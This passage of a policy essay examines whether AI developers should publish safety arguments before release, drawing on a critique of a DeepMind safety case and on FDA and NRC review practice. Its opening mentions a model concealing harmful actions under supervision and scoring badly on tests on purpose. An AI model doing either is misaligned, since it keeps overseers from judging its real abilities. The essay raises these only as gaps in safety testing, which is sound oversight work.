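The reviewers objected most strongly to the first step. DeepMind reasoned that people under ordinary supervision cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar supervision would have to be exceptionally good at concealment to cause it. DeepMind said it supported this with "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short comparison with human employees.

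They offered two counterexamples in which nobody had to hide anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a software error sent millions of unintended orders to the market in 45 minutes.

The CrowdStrike example is better than the Knight Capital one, because Knight Capital's loss did not reach the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which was losses above $1 billion. DeepMind could also reply that both were accidents, whereas its safety case concerns a model with harmful goals. But it would then need evidence that people who intend harm cannot do as much damage as people who make mistakes.

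The reviewers accepted more of the second step. They thought the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model performed poorly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the broader claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. DeepMind had also not ruled out that the model scored badly on purpose.

DeepMind had listed several doubts about its own argument, which is good practice, but it did not estimate how likely they were to matter or explain why the remaining risk was acceptable. The reviewers also objected that testing the product is not enough to justify a high-risk use. Aircraft makers, for example, must also show that their organisation and working methods are sound.

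#### The information they lacked

Much of the work went into replacing information that DeepMind had not published.

| What the reviewers needed | What they could find | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| The decision that the safety case supported | It was unclear whether DeepMind had used it for a decision or only for research | Applied the standard for a deployment decision |
| A definition of severe harm | None in the safety case | Used losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties |
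| A description of the whole system | No statement on whether it included tools and long-term memory | Made their own model of the system |
| Who would use it, and for what | "Internal deployment", with few details | Considered use throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees |
| An analysis of how harm could happen | None published with the safety case | Worked out four possible routes |
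| The level of rigour that the risk required | None | Estimated it with a scale from the car industry |

Some of the criticism is hard to judge because DeepMind did not state the purpose of the safety case. The gaps are serious if the company relied on it to deploy the model, but it is unfair to hold the safety case to the standard of a deployment decision if DeepMind wrote it only as research. DeepMind could settle the question in a sentence. The reviewers themselves thought the shortcomings reflected the state of the whole field.

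#### Their recommendations

The reviewers want safety cases from developers to include the missing information. Their other main recommendations are:

- Developers should say how confident they are in the main claim, or at least which parts of the argument are weakest.
- They should explain what would make the safety case invalid. This matters because developers are working to improve some of the same abilities that the safety case says the model lacks.
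- If they withhold evidence, they should say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, let trusted reviewers see it.
- Reviewers should make their own analysis of the risks before reading the developer's.
- Some form of open review should take place even when parts of the evidence are confidential.

They also recommended closer contact between the two sides. If DeepMind had replied quickly, they might have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing analysis instead of spending weeks on a substitute.

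The review took about four months of one person's full-time work. Six people working full time might have finished in three weeks, if they could divide the tasks efficiently. This work covers one round of criticism, with no time for DeepMind to answer or for the reviewers to check its answer.

AI companies release models faster than a part-time team can review them. In the two months from 24 July 2026, Anthropic published system cards for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, and on 22 September it released Claude Opus 5.5. A team that began reviewing Opus 5 at the pace of the DeepMind review would still have been a month from finishing when Opus 5.5 came out.

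## Would publishing first make AI deployment decisions more open to challenge?

The argument that AI companies should follow the example of the FDA and the NRC has five premises:

1. A company can publish its safety argument in useful detail before it releases a model.
2. Competent outsiders will examine the argument in time.
3. Someone must answer their objections.
4. The company can still change its decision.
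5. The gain outweighs the cost.

If the first four claims are true, publishing first would make a release more open to challenge. A company could accept all four and still decide the drawbacks are too great.

### Published comparisons with drug approval

Most authors who compare AI with drugs ask whether a government should approve AI models before release. Requiring approval goes further than asking companies to publish an argument. But the two are related, since drug companies hand over their evidence partly because they cannot sell a drug without approval.

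The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) makes a detailed case that developers should have to show that a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which other companies build products, is safe before it reaches the market. The report draws on interviews with 20 experts and compares foundation models with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices. In *An FDA for AI?*, a Tech Policy Press interview, its authors added that an approval process gives a regulator valuable information before the risks spread, and that the FDA built its expertise this way.

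The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) neither supports nor opposes a new agency. The institute thought that a regulator has most power before a product goes on sale, but that the FDA's approach suited particular applications better than the models underneath them. A regulator can test whether a program that reads X-rays finds tumours, but it cannot test a general-purpose model for every use because nobody knows all the uses in advance. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted a check on the model itself because a fault there can spread to every product built on it.

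A safety case avoids part of this problem. A developer can limit its claim to stated dangers, such as cyberattacks, so a reader can examine it without considering every possible use. But the reader then learns nothing about other harms. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, has warned that the industry's proposals mostly concern catastrophes and may miss harms to civil rights, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

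In the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill, a catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A model that unfairly rejected thousands of job applicants would not meet that threshold, so an argument that covered only catastrophic risk could leave it out. If a company published the scope of its argument before release, a critic could at least object that it was too narrow.

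AI Now quotes Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who oppose approval requirements and called such proposals "a dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". Their criticism also covered mandatory impact statements that need government approval, so they would probably oppose some legal duties to publish. They have less reason to object to a company publishing voluntarily.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed that laws should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. Reviewers could then examine how a company makes decisions without starting again for each release.

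### Recent proposals for review before release

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind want outsiders to examine the most advanced models before the public can use them, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The table compares their proposals with two from government. The details come from Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, Quartz, Hassabis's essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, and Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

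| Proposal | Who would examine the model or its tests | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump's executive order, June 2026 | Federal agencies, for up to 30 days before release | No |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and independent auditors | Yes |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | At least one independent evaluator, who reviews the company's findings | Yes |
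| Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, July 2026 | A standards body, for up to 30 days before release | Not at first |
| Expert panel convened by California's governor, November 2026 | Independent auditors licensed by the state | Yes |

These proposals rely mainly on selected experts. Anthropic would also require companies to publish summaries of their test results. Hassabis would put independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers on the standards body's board, but he did not include a public comment period.

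### Publishing enough detail to criticise

Publishing a detailed safety argument could help criminals, for example by describing in full how testers got round a model's safeguards. Publishing the test questions could also spoil the test, because developers might train later models on them. Companies also have trade secrets to protect.

Both regulators give their advisers information that the public does not receive. An AI company could do the same by letting reviewers with security clearance read the complete safety argument and giving everyone else the claims, the reasoning and a summary of the results. The public version would mark each omission and explain what the missing evidence was meant to prove.

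Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, worked out a similar division for models that companies use internally. They weighed the benefits and risks of disclosing each kind of information: the model's capabilities, its use, its safeguards and the company's oversight of it. Companies could use the results to decide what belongs in a public system card and what should go only to regulators.

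OpenAI published some of its test results for Astra two days before the release, so it evidently thought those figures were safe to share.

But outsiders will see the least evidence about the most serious risks. If a company's argument depends on tests about biological weapons, the public version may contain little more than the conclusion. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that outsiders may struggle to tell whether a regulator has properly reviewed a long, technical and partly secret safety case. They suggested that regulators publish guidance on how they review safety cases, explain individual decisions or let auditors check their work.

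The US government has kept even its review procedure secret. Under Trump's order, the National Security Agency sets a classified threshold for which models qualify for government review. The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covered.

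Critics cannot argue that a model fails a standard that only the government and a few companies have read. Stan (2026) pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had seen the rules but most open-source developers had not. A coalition of groups from the left and right has asked the government to publish the framework. The government may have good reasons to classify the tests, but it is hard to see why it needs to hide how long a review lasts or how a company can reply.

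### Finding people to read it

Few people know enough about advanced AI to judge a safety argument, and many of them work for the companies that build it. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that the FDA, too, depends on industry expertise in new fields. Judging the argument is also harder for outsiders because they cannot use a model before its release.

Critics may not always need access to a company's internal information. The DeepMind reviewers' most serious objection was to the reasoning, which they could read in public documents. Other objections may come from people who know little about AI but a lot about hospitals or power grids. Rival companies have the skill and motive to look for mistakes, but they also have a reason to exaggerate them.

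Outsiders cannot check test results in this way. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore recommended giving evaluators and civil society groups different levels of access to a model, with public computing facilities to help them test it. Hassabis wants his standards body to develop tests that the companies have not seen. A panel with access could check the results while other readers examined the reasoning.

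The panel would also need to be independent. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so they can keep working with them. The California panel recommended that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, which would be closer to the FDA's system. A reader who has no contract with the company doesn't face this pressure.

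It is uncertain how many competent people would read the argument, or whether they would find flaws that the chosen reviewers missed. No outsider clearly found such a flaw in the case of aducanumab. An AI company could learn more by publishing one argument early and counting the objections its own staff had not considered.

### Making someone answer

An FDA committee advises an agency that can refuse to approve a drug. AI has no equivalent agency, and Trump expressly ruled out compulsory licensing in his order. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no existing law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. A company could therefore lose an argument with its critics and release the model anyway.

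Bogen, who runs CDT's AI governance work and previously worked on responsible AI at Meta, said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". This is a strong objection to relying on criticism alone, but critics can be entitled to an answer without having the power to block a decision. NRC staff, for example, rejected the ACRS's advice on Terrestrial Energy's reactor but explained why.

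An AI company could promise to answer its critics in the same way before it decides. Buhl and colleagues thought regulators could also start by requiring safety cases without having the power to stop a release. This would let regulators gain experience before a legislature decided whether to give them more authority.

The duty to answer could fall on several bodies:

| Who answers | What would be needed | Main weakness |
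|---|---|---|
| The company | A public promise | It judges criticism of its own product and can withdraw the promise |
| A standards body | Agreement among companies and federal oversight | Most of its money would probably come from the industry |
| A state regulator | A new state law | Companies may face different rules in different states |
| A federal agency | An act of Congress | The president may veto it |

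A federal law would be difficult to pass. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will have 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats. They would need four more Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, or 11 more Senate votes and up to 40 more House votes to override a presidential veto. A duty to publish and reply might attract more support than a licensing system because it would restrict companies less.

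The federal government already influences some releases without such a law. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that in June 2026 the government effectively restricted Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 temporarily. A month earlier, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) questioned whether the president had legal authority to make companies submit their models for review. Officials who intervene this way could at least publish their safety objection and the company's reply.

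### Objecting before the company is committed

By the time a company publishes its argument, it has paid to train the model and may have promised it to customers, so its staff may read objections only to prepare a defence. A drug sponsor is just as committed to its product, but the FDA decides whether to approve the drug, while an AI company decides for itself whether to deploy its model.

Companies sometimes stop at a late stage, so commercial commitment does not make a release inevitable. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the leaders of both companies cited their recent decisions to pause the testing and release of models that did not meet their safety standards. But the companies made those decisions themselves, and they might give an outsider's objection less weight than a warning from their own staff.

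An objection can also succeed without stopping a release. The company could strengthen a safeguard or offer the model to fewer customers, much as Biogen agreed to a narrower label for aducanumab. These changes cost less than cancelling a product, so critics are more likely to win them.

The company could also invite criticism earlier. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out an approval system based mainly on aircraft certification. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for legal deployment, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. If a company published such requirements and test plans before it had the results, critics could question the tests while they were still easy to change. The company would also find it harder to drop a test the model had failed.

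It would be easier to hold a company to a promise to publish its argument 30 days before a release than to existing promises, which may be much vaguer. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, under which the company "may also solicit external expert input prior to making final decisions".

### Delay, rivalry and staged meetings

A waiting period delays customers' access to a useful model, and those customers may include people trying to find security flaws before criminals do. If only one company waits, it may also lose business to competitors. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, argues that every unpredictable pause in access to American models could push users towards Chinese ones, which are cheaper and nearly as capable.

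This argument works better against sudden pauses than against a fixed waiting period, which customers can plan for. The article itself concludes that the United States needs a formal review body. If all American companies had to wait, the rule would give none of them an advantage over the others. Hassabis suggested that the rules could also cover advanced foreign models offered in the United States, but American companies could still lose customers abroad.

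Compulsory review may favour the largest companies, which can afford it most easily. The Decoder raised this possibility about OpenAI's proposal and noted that strict rules could keep cheaper Chinese models out of the American market. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested lighter requirements for small companies with fewer users, and Hassabis would exempt all but the most advanced models.

Officials could also abuse a review. Juan Londoño, of the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that government involvement in choosing a model's early users could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Publishing the safety argument and the objections to it offers some protection, because it makes a politically motivated refusal harder to defend.

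Companies and their rivals could manipulate public meetings. A company might fill the room with satisfied customers, much as drug sponsors benefit from the testimony of grateful patients, and a rival might send speakers to cause delay. A written exchange would reduce both problems. Reviewers could group similar objections and send them to the company in a letter, as the ACRS does, and the company would have to reply to each point. This would lose some of the value of face-to-face questioning, but a short public meeting could address any points still in dispute.

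### How long the public would need

The FDA tells a drug sponsor about a committee meeting 55 business days in advance, or about 77 calendar days. Not all of that time is delay, because FDA staff continue their review during it. But an AI company that began such a process only when a model was ready for release would face a long wait. Anthropic released models on 9 June, 24 July, 1 September and 22 September 2026, at intervals of 45, 39 and 21 days. If each model had started a 77-day process on its release date, three would have been under review at the same time on 22 September.

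A shorter process could still allow serious criticism. The DeepMind review took about 90 person-days, or three weeks for six people working full time. The table shows how much work the same team could do in waiting periods of different lengths.

| Waiting period | Working days | Effort available from six people | Share of a DeepMind-sized review | What readers could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | At most 2 | 12 working days | 13% | Read the argument and notice an obvious gap |
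| 10 days | About 7 | 42 working days | 47% | Examine the main assumptions and consult a specialist |
| 30 days | About 21 | 126 working days | 140% | Complete the review, receive an answer and check it |

Two days can be enough to spot a simple problem, such as the difficulty of monitoring Astra. But critics would have almost no time to explain a more complicated objection, and the company would have even less time to answer.

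A 30-day period could work as follows:

| Days before the decision | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 | The company publishes its argument and gives cleared reviewers the complete version |
| 9 | Reviewers and members of the public submit their objections |
| 4 | The company publishes its answers |
| 1 | Reviewers publish a letter on any objections that remain |
| 0 | The company decides and publishes its reasons |

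If Anthropic had started a 30-day wait on each of its four release dates, every model would have come out 30 days later, with the same intervals between releases. Reviewers would have had two models to examine at once for nine days, from 22 September to 1 October. The company could shorten the delay by publishing its argument while it finished other preparations for the release.

These releases were 35 days apart on average, or 25 working days. At 90 working days per review, reviewing Anthropic's models would take about four people working full time. Reviewing the models of five companies that released at the same rate would take 18. That is a small staff for a safety regulator, since Britain's nuclear regulator had around 700 people in 2023, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. The harder task would be finding 18 people with the necessary skills and no ties to the companies.

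Reviewers could save time by concentrating on what is new, as the ACRS does. Suppose a model needed a 30-day review if it had a new dangerous ability or its safeguards had changed, and a ten-day review otherwise. The next table assumes that Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, needed the long review and the other three models needed the short one.

| | Full review of all four models | Full review of the first, short reviews of the rest |
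|---|---|---|
| Total of the four waiting periods | 120 days | 60 days |
| Reviewers' effort | 360 working days | 216 working days |
| Full-time reviewers needed on average | About 4 | About 2 |
| Time with two models under review | 9 days | None |

Claude Opus 5 might have qualified for a short review, since Anthropic found it no more capable overall than Fable 5. Astra would have needed a long one because it reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. The company should not decide alone which review applies, so outsiders would need to see the comparison and have a chance to dispute it.

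**Example – Five small improvements**

A company sells an AI model that helps chemists plan experiments. Reviewers give it 100 dangerous tasks, and it completes 20. They accept the release on the understanding that they will review the model again before the number reaches 30.

To save time, the company and the reviewers agree that a new version needs a full review only if it completes over 10 per cent more tasks than the previous version. The next version completes 22 tasks, exactly 10 per cent more than the previous version's 20, so it avoids a full review. The four after that complete 24, 26, 28 and 30, and they avoid one too because each increase is below 10 per cent.

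Nobody has broken the rule, but the model has reached the limit without a second full review. If the reviewers had compared each version with the original, which they had fully examined, the version that completed 24 tasks would have needed a new review because it was 20 per cent better.

### Releasing a model in stages

A company could instead release a model to a few customers, watch how they use it, and then widen access or withdraw it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) includes gradual release among the strategies that may suit different levels of risk. Real use can reveal problems that nobody would find by reading a safety argument. AI Now noted that many AI systems, unlike drugs, change after release, so a single review beforehand is not enough.

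A company can withdraw a model if it runs the model on its own computers and customers reach it over the internet. The US government issued its directive on Claude Fable 5 three days after Anthropic launched the model, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI. The California panel wants developers of large systems to show they can shut down their models, and state officials to be able to order an emergency shutdown if a company refuses to act.

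However, withdrawing a model cannot undo all the harm it has already done. A criminal who used it to steal files, for example, would still have them. AI Now found that the FDA is much less effective at acting against a product once it is on the market. An AI company may also hesitate to withdraw a model that its customers depend on.

Gradual release would be more open to challenge if the company published its argument when the first customers received the model, then waited 30 days before offering it to everyone else. The company could earn money and collect evidence during the wait, and critics could see both the argument and the early results before the wider release. Their objections would come too late to protect the first customers, so this approach would suit a model whose main danger comes from widespread use better than one that a single user could turn into a weapon.

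This approach does not work if the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model. People with suitable computers can then copy the weights, remove the safeguards and run the model where the company cannot monitor it. The company cannot recall the copies, so critics need to see the argument before the weights come out. The company could offer the model over the internet first, but that trial would show little about what people might do after removing the safeguards. Hassabis's proposal could cover both open and closed models.

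Staged release also comes too late for a company's own use of its models. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan by Americans for Responsible Innovation to make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. The California panel would also make them report how much computing power they devote to this work. *Certified Safe* goes further and requires a regulator's permission before training starts, but it lists unauthorised internal use among the main difficulties in enforcement.

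A 30-day public review of every internal version would be impractical because developers constantly test and change their models. Rivals would also learn about products that might never go on sale. A company could instead publish one safety argument for all its internal use, covering which staff may use a new model, what the model may connect to, who monitors it and what would make the company stop using it. Outsiders could examine those rules before the company trained its next model, and again whenever it wanted to relax them.
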